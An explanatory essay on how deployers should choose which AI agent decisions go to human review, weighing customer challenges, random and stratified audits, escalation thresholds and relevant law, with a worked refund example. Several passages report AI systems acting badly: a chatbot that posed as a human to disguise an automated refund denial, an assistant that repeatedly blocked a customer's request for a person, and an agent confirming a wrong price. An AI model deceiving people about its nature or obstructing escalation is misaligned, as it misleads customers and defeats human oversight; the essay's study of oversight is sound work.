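# Who should be able to trigger human review of an AI agent's decisions

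## What triggers a human review, and what a review can do

In a human review, a person looks at something an AI agent has done or is about to do, and has the power to change it. Companies now let AI agents pay refunds, cancel orders, close accounts and send messages, and the agents handle far more cases than staff could read. Only a few cases can go to a person, and there is no agreement on who or what should pick them.

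Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that an $80 kettle never arrived and asks for a refund. In less than a minute, the shop's agent finds two other refunds in the customer's order history from the past six months, classes the request as abuse, refuses it and closes the account. The customer, whose parcels really do keep going missing from the porch, wants somebody to look again. The shop might want that too, since it has just lost a good customer, but it won't know unless something flags the case. The agent has no stake in the outcome, though its builders can program it to pass a case to a person when the evidence is thin. A consumer regulator would care less about this case than about whether the agent treats thousands of people the same way. The decision also affects the customer's father, whom the shop doesn't know about, because his birthday present was an open order on the closed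 account.

### The terms

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act never defines the term, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, also reports no consensus. Still, the working idea is fairly stable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, includes only systems that change their surroundings through tools "rather than merely conversing with users". An AI agent, then, is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts and does not only produce text.

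A customer service agent, as Nannini and colleagues describe it, retrieves the order history, writes the reply, processes refunds, modifies orders and hands some cases on. Reid and colleagues give the example of SiriusXM's Harmony, which has authority over refunds. Agents can have greater powers outside customer service. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of some 177,000 tools built for agents, describes tools that manage bank accounts and workspace permissions.

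The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for it. In the kettle case, the customer is the user, though only in the sense that the agent is handling their request, and the shop is the deployer, which writes the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because a user may ask for something that the deployer's policy forbids. An affected person is anyone a decision affects, whether or not they are the user. The father is one example, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives another, a second traveller on a booking that someone else's agent cancels.

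A trigger is the event that brings a decision before a human reviewer. In a human review, a person with both the information and the power to change the decision examines it. Some of what companies offer customers as human review does not meet that definition. That Privacy Guy's *Bolt's ChatBot Runs Amok*, one blogger's account, describes a support chatbot that acknowledged a missing food item, twice refused a refund, and switched personas so that an automated denial looked like a human one. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, a consumer column from August 2026, describes a PayPal customer whose account hackers had emptied. Four times, the company's assistant offered to connect the customer to a person, the customer typed yes, and the assistant made the same offer again.

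Even when a person does the review, they may lack the information or power to do it well. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a reviewer may get only a compressed summary written by the agent under review. By contrast, *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, gives the people who settle its disputed test runs the user's request, the relevant policy, the agent's tool calls, and the state of the system before and after. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools, and roll back actions. Reviewers without these powers can approve what an agent does but cannot really intervene.

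A challenge is a person's request for review of a particular decision, and an appeal is a challenge with a formal procedure. A system is contestable if the people it affects can dispute its decisions and get them changed. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea more broadly, for systems "open and responsive to human intervention" from design onwards. It distinguishes the human controllers who run a system from the people subject to its decisions.

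Public documents about agents describe monitoring far more often than checkpoints or ways to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 such documents, 46 of them research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring or activity records in 37, a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, and a way to challenge an action in 1, Alfrink and colleagues' framework, which does not describe a working agent. A single researcher did most of the coding. The counts also measure only what people publish about agents, and a company may well have controls it has never written about.

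### Before the action or after it

A person can review a refund or account closure before it takes effect, or review it afterwards and fix any mistake. IMDA sets out a range of arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves every action. In looser ones, the agent needs approval for significant steps such as payments, or only for critical ones such as deleting a database or paying out more than a set sum. In the loosest, the agent acts without approval, and someone may audit its actions later.

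The timing of the check matters. Surapani and colleagues put it at the tool call, when the agent's plan becomes a command to a payment system or a database. Until then, nothing outside the agent has changed. A checkpoint that appears after the payment has gone through "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo put it.

Some actions are easier to undo than others after a late review. Staff can reopen an account in a minute, but they may be unable to recover a nonrefundable ticket or a cancelled reservation, and then they have to offer compensation instead. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should have beforehand.

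Reviewing decisions before the agent acts on them delays everyone in the queue, including the large majority whose cases the agent got right. Customers can rarely trigger this kind of review, because they cannot object in advance to a closure that the shop hasn't announced. A random draw or a threshold inside the system, by contrast, can trigger a review before or after the action.

A middle course is for the agent to decide now and give notice that the decision will take effect later. *Agency Appellate Systems* (2020), advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) to government agencies about human adjudicators, recommends that agencies' published rules cover whether an appeal automatically suspends a decision while the appeal is open. A shop could adopt automatic suspension by giving seven days' notice before closing any account and keeping the account open while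 a challenge is pending. Pausing a decision to refuse a refund would not help, because the customer is without the money either way.

### One case or the whole system

A reviewer who reopens the customer's account corrects only that case. If the agent treats a customer's third missing parcel as abuse, it will keep closing the accounts of people whose parcels are easily stolen from their porches.

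Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the toilet-paper seller Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent after it gave a customer a wrong answer. A typo in the company's email to the customer gave the new price of $69.50 as the price of 24 rolls instead of 48. When the customer asked about the increase, the agent confirmed the wrong figure. An employee could have just sent the customer the right price, but suspending the agent protected anyone else who might have asked.

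Some faults are hard to see in a single case. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), which also concerns human decisions, recommends that government agencies look for misapplied legal standards, procedural violations, and adjudicators who apply the same law differently. A reviewer may spot a misapplied standard in one case file but must compare at least two to find inconsistency, and a challenge normally provides only one.

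### Acting wrongly and refusing wrongly

Even with full records, it can be hard to tell whether an agent was right to pay or refuse a refund. *BLINDSPOT* uses automatic checks to find what an agent changed, and sends a case to human reviewers if those checks don't settle whether the agent's "refusal or completion was justified".

A customer who is wrongly refused usually knows about it and has every reason to write again. If the agent wrongly pays a fraudster, the shop loses $80 and receives no complaint. Other wrong actions hurt someone outside the conversation. Shi and DiFranzo observe that people who never saw the request "may discover the action only through its consequences", as the father does when no present arrives.

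Actions can draw complaints too, as closing the account did. Whether a mistake draws a complaint depends on whether the person who loses by it knows about the loss and can trace it to a decision. This is usually the case with refusals but often not with actions. A shop that hears only from complainants will therefore see more of its wrong refusals than of its wrong payments, and if it adjusts the agent on that evidence, the agent may end up paying out too easily.

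### Ten thousand decisions, five hundred reviews

As an invented example, suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 400 (4%) wrong, and the staff can review 500. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers correct every error in the decisions they review. This is optimistic, since people who face one approval request after another approve nearly all of them, but it lets us focus on which decisions to review.

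The shop can't practically review everything the agent does. At fifteen minutes a review, 500 reviews take 125 hours, most of one person's working month. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, or about sixteen people working full time, which would leave the shop little reason to run the agent. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of everything agents do "impractical at scale". *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, also warns that review quality drops when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Reid and colleagues recommend a ceiling on each reviewer's load, above which the deployer must slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. The shop could perhaps manage 600 reviews, or 1,000, but it would still need a rule for choosing which cases to review.

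A perfect rule would send all 400 errors to the staff and leave 100 reviews unused. A rule no better than chance would turn up about 20 errors, or 4% of 500. A bad rule could do worse if it sent reviewers mostly decisions that are easy for the agent.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 400 of them wrong, and a rule selects 500 for review. If reviewers find and change 150 wrong decisions, the reversal rate, meaning the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, is 30%. The agent's error rate is still 4%, and a reader who confused the two rates would think it had made 3,000 wrong decisions.

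There are four main answers to who or what should choose the 500:

- The affected person can demand a review, a right that some laws already grant for certain automated decisions.
- Chance can choose, in a random audit, where the shop draws decisions by lot and reviews them whether or not anyone objected.
- The system can escalate a decision to a person whenever doubt or the stakes cross a set threshold.
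- Each party can have a challenge budget, a limited number of challenges to spend where it likes, often with successful ones given back.

Deployers can combine different triggers for review. ACUS suggests that government agencies consider reviewing some decisions that nobody appealed, and letting adjudicators refer questions to a higher level in the middle of a case. Alfrink and colleagues describe a second automated system, outside the deployer's control, that flags a case for human review when it disagrees with the first. It can run continuously or when someone affected asks. The three triggers in *Agent-Native Applications* all come from the system: a list of actions that always need review, a request from the agent itself, and signs of trouble such as unusual behaviour or rising cost.

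The best answer depends on what the reviews are for. ACUS wants government agencies to decide that first, because the purpose should determine which cases an appeal body hears. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Models for Agency Appellate Review* (2021), an essay by the researchers who studied those bodies, lists at least seven objectives, starting with "error correction or prevention". Four aims matter most for AI agents.

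To correct errors, reviewers need to see the decisions most likely to be wrong, but to measure errors they need a representative sample of all decisions. If the aim is deterrence, the threat of review has to work on people, because an AI, as Reid and colleagues note, "is not sanctionable". It might deter a deployer from leaving a cheap but error-prone agent running, or customers from falsely claiming that parcels are missing. The remaining aim is to give people a say. Alfrink and colleagues draw on earlier research which holds that having a voice in the process makes decisions seem fairer, particularly to people with little power. A customer can benefit from a proper hearing even if the reviewer upholds the refusal, and a count of corrected errors won't include that benefit.

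The same 500 reviews have to serve all of these aims. A shop that uses them all on the cases that look most doubtful might correct 300 errors and still not know whether the month contained 400 or 1,000. If it chose all 500 cases at random, it would have a fair estimate of the error rate, but about 380 errors would go uncorrected. Under either plan, the customer with the missing kettle cannot ask for a hearing.

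## The case for letting the affected person demand review

Supporters of a right to challenge first point out that the kettle customer knows things the shop's agent doesn't. The agent had an order history with two earlier refunds. The customer knows that thieves work the street and that the neighbours have lost parcels too, and may have a doorbell video of the latest theft. A better agent couldn't learn any of this from the same order history. A good agent would ask before refusing, but a customer who can challenge the decision can present this evidence without being asked for it.

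The customer who lost $80 will also often gather and write up the evidence for free, work the shop would otherwise have to pay an auditor to do. But a fraudster who wants $80 also has a reason to complain, so the shop can't use motive to tell honest complaints from dishonest ones.

Supporters also argue that because the shop made a decision about this customer, it owes the customer an answer, even if the decision was right.

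In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a legal right to contest AI decisions. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI rely mostly on measures for whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments, which they would keep alongside the individual right. They model this right on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes something from a person, and see merit in extending due process to decisions by private companies.

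A challenge can also help people who never made one. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which summarises a 2024 workshop on AI in American government, points out that a dispute over one decision can uncover an error in the system. The shop could then fix its rule on missing parcels for everyone.

### How many errors the challenges would find

The shop's agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, 400 of them wrong. Suppose all 400 went against customers, which is a generous assumption because nobody appeals a refund they shouldn't have received. If 10% of the wronged customers and 1% of the correctly treated ones challenge, there will be 40 justified challenges and 96 unjustified ones, so 29% will be justified. Staff could review all 136 in 34 of their 125 available hours, but the other 360 errors would remain.

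Challenged decisions are about seven times as likely to be wrong as randomly chosen ones, entirely because wronged people challenge more often than rightly treated people do. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *w* the share of wronged people who challenge and *r* the share of rightly treated people who do, the justified share of challenges is *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*). When *w* and *r* are equal, this share equals *e*, and the shop would do just as well to review cases at random.

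The 10% and 1% are invented, and real appeal rates may be quite different. If 5% of the rightly treated customers challenge instead of 1%, the staff face 520 challenges, more than they can review. Only 8% of those are justified, and at least 360 errors still stand. If instead half of the wronged customers challenge, while the other rate stays at 1%, there are 296 challenges, 68% of them justified, and 200 errors stand. As long as the staff can review every challenge, discouraging unfounded ones saves time but doesn't correct any more errors. To correct more errors through challenges, the shop has to get more wronged customers to make them.

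### An answer even when the decision was right

Suppose now that the customer has been lying about the parcels. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives one reason the shop might still owe them a hearing. People who can't tell why a system acted will experience even its accurate decisions as arbitrary. Abiri treats legitimacy as the widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully, and argues that good performance doesn't produce this belief by itself. Social media companies gave people far more reach than they had before, but still faced a crisis of trust over who had put the companies in charge of public speech. Abiri's remedy includes a "credible second look", meaning accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress.

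This argument is about what people will accept, so it falls a little short of what supporters want. If only acceptance mattered, the shop could send a warm letter from a reviewer who never changes anything, and some customers would be satisfied. To show that the shop *owes* an answer, supporters also need a moral premise, roughly that a person who loses something by a decision is entitled to reasons for it. Most people would probably grant that premise for a lost job or benefit. It is less compelling for a kettle, and even less so when the customer is lying, though the shop can't be sure of that until someone has listened to the customer.

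*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people want a right like this only for the mistakes it fixes. In a conjoint experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems, picking the one they would prefer to face. The systems varied independently and at random on six features, so that the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. The features were who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it came with an explanation, a human evaluation from the start on request (the opt-out), human re-review after a rejection (the appeal) and an independent bias audit.

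| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

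Job seekers did not want an appeal more from a system that wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants than from one that wrongly rejects 10%, as they should have if they valued it only as a way to fix mistakes. The results rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction for the appeal and the opt-out, and of more than 5 for the audit. The advantage of human involvement varied more and, if anything, shrank as errors rose, from about 29 points at the two lower error rates to 24 at the highest.

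Wang and colleagues conclude that the results don't support a simple error-correction account and are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. The data don't support a much stronger conclusion. Respondents may have suspected that an appeal inside a bad system would be bad too, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. They may also have just picked the list of features with more good things on it, without considering how the error rate affects the value of an appeal. The choices were hypothetical, the appeal cost nothing to use, and the respondents came from an online panel that doesn't represent job seekers in general. Still, the result gives companies some reason to doubt that a more accurate agent would make their appeals desk unnecessary.

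### How much procedure an $80 refund deserves

American courts have a test for how much procedure a decision calls for. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped, argued that it should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure gets the decision wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
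- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge because it thought that most such decisions depended on doctors' written reports, so an oral hearing before benefits stopped would add little, and he could still have a full hearing afterwards. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before New York City cut off welfare payments. Welfare recipients had less to live on, and their cases depended more often on whether an official believed them.

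Constitutional due process binds governments, not shops, so the kettle customer couldn't rely on this test in court, but it is still sensible and easy to apply. The private interest is $80 and an account, which is small next to a disability benefit. On the second factor, the customer has a stronger case than Eldridge did. The order history misled the agent, and only the customer can supply the facts that would correct it, so an extra safeguard that lets the customer speak is worth a lot. The third factor is fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time, or $7.50 if the shop pays its reviewers $30 an hour.

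With the invented rates from before, a challenged refusal has a 29% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it recovers about $23.50 on average, three times what the review costs. A refusal picked at random has only a 4% chance of being wrong, and reviewing it recovers $3.20, less than half the cost. On these figures, the shop should review refusals when customers ask, but not review every refusal. The calculation leaves out the closed account and the value of being heard, so it understates the customer's case. But the result also depends heavily on few rightly refused customers asking for review. If more than about 4% of them do, the average review costs more than it recovers.

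Even if a customer can get a review, someone must still decide what form it takes. Kaminski and Urban compare four existing schemes and sort contest procedures along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix the steps, to standards, which state a general aim and leave the details to whoever runs the process. The second runs from mainly procedural schemes to schemes that also give people a substantive right, so that the reviewer has a legal test to apply to the outcome.

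The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to offer some way to contest automated decisions, but it specifies little about the process or the grounds for a challenge. Kaminski and Urban complained in 2021 that regulators had yet to give meaningful guidance on what the right involves. American copyright law's notice-and-takedown scheme is also procedural, but its steps are fixed. A website removes material when a rights holder sends a notice, and if the uploader sends a counter-notice, the website restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the rights holder sues. The EU's "right to be forgotten" specifies more about the grounds for a challenge and less about the steps. People can require a search engine to drop results about them that are, for example, outdated or irrelevant, and the search company has to judge which results qualify.

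The remaining scheme, for disputed credit card charges under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, has fixed steps as well as a substantive right. It covers the kettle because the act counts goods that never arrived as a billing error. The cardholder writes to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and, within two billing cycles or 90 days at most, either correct the bill or explain why it won't. Meanwhile it can't collect the disputed sum. So an American customer who paid by credit card can already challenge the charge, but only with the card issuer, not the shop, and the challenge won't reopen the account.

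Fixed steps seem to suit a shop that makes thousands of similar decisions better than a standard does. The agent can carry out most of the steps itself, and a customer can tell when the shop has missed a deadline. A standard suits decisions that vary widely, but it lets a reluctant company design a process that people can't find.

### What the law grants in late 2026

Four laws give or will soon give people a right to an explanation or a review of some automated decisions. The newest, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

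| Law | Who may ask | About which decisions | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | The person whose data the company used to decide about them | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | If the decision rests on a contract or explicit consent: human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and to contest |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The same | The same | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a chance to contest |
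| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to the decision who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A consumer, employee or job applicant who gets an adverse outcome | Decisions that an automated system materially influenced in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services | A plain-language notice within 30 days and, on request, a way to correct wrong data and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

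Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits a company from making a significant decision by automated means alone unless it needs to do so for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A law that authorises such a decision must supply its own safeguards. A company that receives a request has a month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities gives the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. The kettle customer's closed account therefore has a fair chance of qualifying, but the refused $80 is more doubtful.

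Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped that change. The states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The German AI news site KIberblick reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text and adopt it.

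Since 5 February 2026, UK law has allowed companies to make most significant decisions automatically, which it previously prohibited, as long as they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. British customers lost some protection against automated decisions but kept the right to dispute them. In both the EU and the UK, that right does not apply if a human took a real part in the decision, so whether a customer can use it depends on what counts as a real part.

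Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review. It covers systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not a shop's refund decisions. There is some doubt about when people can rely on it. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes amendments that postpone certain duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, and KIberblick reports that the AI Act delays have been in force since July. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the main duties on high-risk systems, but it relies on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to explain a decision before December 2027.

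Colorado's right is wider than the European ones in that it applies whenever an automated system materially influenced the decision, even if a person signed it off. It is weaker in other respects. The phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable" lets a deployer argue that a review would cost too much, and the state attorney general's rules, due by 1 January 2027, will have to clarify what the phrase means. The act largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, and treats insurers subject to a separate state law on algorithms as already compliant. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected job applicant who is refused a review can't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem before taking action.

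Colorado's act doesn't help the kettle customer because it doesn't cover shopping. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which is how the shop would describe its abuse check. None of the four laws helps the customer's father, because the agent made no decision about him.

### Whether the right favours the articulate

People who find it easy to write a firm, well-organised letter will use a right to challenge more than people who don't. Suppose half of the 400 wronged customers are in the first group, and 18% of that group challenge, compared with 2% of the other half. The shop still receives 40 justified challenges, but 36 of them come from the first group. Staff will also learn mostly about the errors that affect that group, and will adjust the agent to fix those. A review desk that mainly serves good letter-writers would be a modest example of what Levesque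 (2024) calls "analog privilege", the ability of elites to stay exempt from the AI systems that other people have to live under.

Supporters of the right mostly don't deny this. They answer that companies and lawmakers can make decisions much easier to challenge, beginning with notice. Lawfare calls notice "a prerequisite of contestability" and says it should be understandable and actionable, because an opaque letter can keep people from using a right they have on paper. Colorado's act requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. But a clear notice is only useful if the process it describes exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which makes employers explain how to request an alternative process, although the rules don't oblige them to provide one.

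The next reply is to give people plain reasons for decisions. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules. Thornhill argues that telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute. If the employer instead says it found four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, the applicant can check the record or ask whether the employer applied the requirement properly. Similarly, the kettle customer would struggle to answer "your account shows unusual activity", but could answer "this is your third missing parcel in six months" by explaining about the porch. Lawfare adds that people must be able to raise relevant facts that the automated process left out; otherwise, the customer's explanation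 wouldn't count.

Customers who aren't used to arguing benefit from a letter that gives good reasons, because they can use those reasons to build much of their case. Fraudsters can also learn from them where the limit is. Colorado's act addresses this risk by excusing deployers from disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes. A shop that gives reasons will probably lose a little money to fraudsters who stop at two claims every six months, but that loss seems tolerable.

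Some people need more help than a clear letter. At the workshop that Lawfare describes, a participant with severe physical disabilities spoke about how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it adopted an automated process for assessing need, and lawyers described struggling daily with agencies on behalf of such clients. A representative can help a great deal when the decision concerns someone's home care, but no lawyer will take on a dispute over an $80 kettle. The customer could have a chatbot write the letter in seconds, which would help the people the objection is about, but it would also help everyone else. If chatbots raised the challenge rate to 30% among wronged customers and 10% among the rest, the shop would receive 1,080 challenges a month, more than twice what its staff can review, and only 11% would be justified.

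Collective complaints avoid some of this, because one complaint can stand for many people. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to the data protection authority or go to court for them, and allows EU countries to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. An organisation that collected complaints from thirty customers whose accounts were closed over stolen parcels could show a pattern that no customer could see alone. If the shop then changed its rule and reopened every account closed under it, customers who had never complained would benefit too. Abiri asks for remedies like this, which "fix both outcomes and rules". But the organisation still has to hear about the problem from somebody, and it won't hear from people who never learned that an agent had acted.

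## The case for reviewing decisions drawn at random

Random selection can pick the cases of people who can't ask for a review because they never learn that an agent has acted. If the shop draws its 500 reviews at random, a customer who bought a kettle elsewhere without complaining has the same 5% chance of a review as one who writes a persuasive complaint. A fraudster who got $80 from the shop, and won't ask for a review, also has that chance of being reviewed.

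Random selection can catch errors in decisions that the agent's own checks did not flag, which a system that escalates only doubtful cases would miss. Complainants choose what to complain about, and a deployer that picks its own cases can pick flattering ones, but neither can influence a fair draw. The draw is only fair if someone other than the people under review keeps the list of decisions and runs the selection. They should run it after the agent has decided, so that nobody can take special care over the chosen cases.

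In *The New Due Process*, legal scholars Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) make a similar argument about American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer and error rates are high. They argue that due process must include what courts do to get decisions right at scale, as well as procedures for "litigants with the capacity to seize them". By the same reasoning, a shop's customer who stays silent has as good a claim to a correct decision as one who complains.

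A random audit is a poor way to find errors. Its 500 reviews turn up about 20, compared with 40 from the 136 challenges in the earlier example. It is useful mainly because the shop can use the results to infer something about the errors the audit didn't find.

### What 20 errors reveal about the other 380

The standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the agent's error rate and *n* is the number of randomly drawn decisions that staff review. For the shop, that is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or about 0.0088. About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or 1.7 percentage points here. If reviewers find 20 errors, the shop can estimate that the error rate is between 2.3% and 5.7%, or between 230 and 570 wrong decisions in the month.

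That is a wide range, and halving it takes four times as many reviews. Pooling a year's 6,000 reviews would bring the margin down to half a point, as long as the agent stays the same. The margin doesn't depend on the total number of decisions, apart from a small correction when the sample is a large share of them. If the agent made a million decisions a month, 500 random reviews would still measure its error rate to within 1.7 points, whereas the number of challenges would probably grow a hundredfold.

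All of this depends on drawing the cases at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how little a set of reviewed cases proves by itself. If staff chose 500 cases in some other way and found 20 errors, they would know only that the month contained between 20 and 9,520 errors, since all 9,500 unreviewed decisions could be wrong.

The estimate also helps the shop judge its appeals desk. With 40 successful challenges, the agent could have made 50 errors or 5,000. If the audit's estimate is 230 to 570 errors, all against customers, then about 7% to 17% of wronged customers successfully challenged the decision.

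A second AI could grade all 10,000 decisions for much less than the staff cost, but it may make more mistakes on some kinds of case than others. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes when the agent had taken few steps, but only 18% to 48% when it had taken many. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score for the judge's average error rates. The corrected scores were still off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. When they added randomly drawn human reviews, the largest bias fell below 0.3 points. They recommend random human audits as the default because the evaluator controls the random draw and doesn't have to trust assumptions about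 the judge.

A shop can combine an AI grader with random human review. Suppose the grader marks 300 of the 10,000 decisions as wrong. Staff review 500 at random and find that, among them, the grader missed eight errors and marked three good decisions as wrong. Each reviewed decision stands for 20, so the corrected estimate is 300 + 20 × (8 − 3) = 400 errors. This method is right on average even if the grader is bad, though a bad grader makes it less precise. However, it may save little human review. Choi and colleagues tested a simpler correction on two sets of exam questions, with 56 pairings of an AI judge and a model on each. Even under idealised assumptions, checking the judge took fewer human labels than a direct random audit in only 6 pairings on the first set and none on the second.

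A manager who checks an audit after every case and stops as soon as the results look good will be wrong much more often than the 5% implied by a 95% interval. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals, recalculated after every case, contained the true rate throughout in only about 54% of runs. The shop should fix the number of reviews in advance or use wider intervals designed for continual checking.

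### Drawing more heavily from high-stakes decisions

A plain lottery gives a decision about a $5 voucher the same chance of review as a decision to close an account. In a stratified sample, the shop sorts its decisions into groups and draws at random within each, taking a larger share from some groups if it chooses. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are high-stakes, such as account closures and large refunds, and that 200 of these are wrong. The other 9,000 decisions also contain 200 errors. A plain lottery that picks 500 decisions would include about 50 high-stakes ones and find about 10 high-stakes errors. If the shop instead drew 200 high-stakes decisions and 300 others, it would find about 40.

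Reviewers would then find about 47 errors, or 9% of the sample. This overstates the true rate of 4%, so the shop has to reweight. It drew one in five of the high-stakes decisions and one in thirty of the others, so each sampled decision counts as 5 if it was high-stakes and 30 if it wasn't. The 40 high-stakes errors therefore represent 200, and the six or seven other errors represent roughly another 200.

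| High-stakes decisions reviewed | Other decisions reviewed | Errors found | Margin on the overall error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (plain lottery) | 450 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 116 | 384 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 300 | 47 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 100 | 82 | 2.6 |

The split of 116 and 384 gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It follows Neyman allocation, which makes the number drawn from each group proportional to the group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. The shop doesn't know those rates at the start, so it would need a pilot round to estimate them, as Ameur and colleagues suggest.

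I expect most shops to prefer reviewing 200 high-stakes decisions and 300 others. Compared with the plain lottery, reviewers find many more errors with this split and lose very little precision on the overall error rate. They can also estimate the error rate among high-stakes decisions to within about 5 points, rather than 11. Reviewing 400 high-stakes decisions goes too far if the shop cares about the overall rate, because each of the 100 other decisions reviewed then has to represent 90.

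Choi and colleagues show that dividing reviews badly among groups can make an estimate much less accurate. They simulated audits of an AI model's answers to exam questions, using 200 human labels and grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 points when they drew equal numbers from every group, including some very small ones, and 2.46 points when they drew in proportion to group size. The estimate can be unbiased even if the groups predict error poorly, but every group needs some reviews. If the shop never draws from vouchers under $5, it can't use reweighting to estimate how many of those it got wrong.

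### When the chance of an audit changes behaviour

Suppose the shop keeps $80 whenever its agent wrongly refuses a refund, and a consumer regulator audits 5% of refusals. If the shop only has to repay the $80 when the regulator finds the error, a wrong refusal costs it $4 on average, and it is still $76 ahead. To make wrong refusals unprofitable, the regulator would have to charge more than $80 / 0.05, or $1,600, for each one it finds. If a deployer cares only about money, an audit deters it when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from the error.

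The regulator could also charge the shop for the estimated total number of wrong refusals. If a one-in-twenty sample contains 20, the estimated total is 400, and the shop owes $32,000 at $80 each, so a small sample doesn't lower the charge. Either way, the shop has to know the chance of an audit in advance but not which decisions the regulator will draw.

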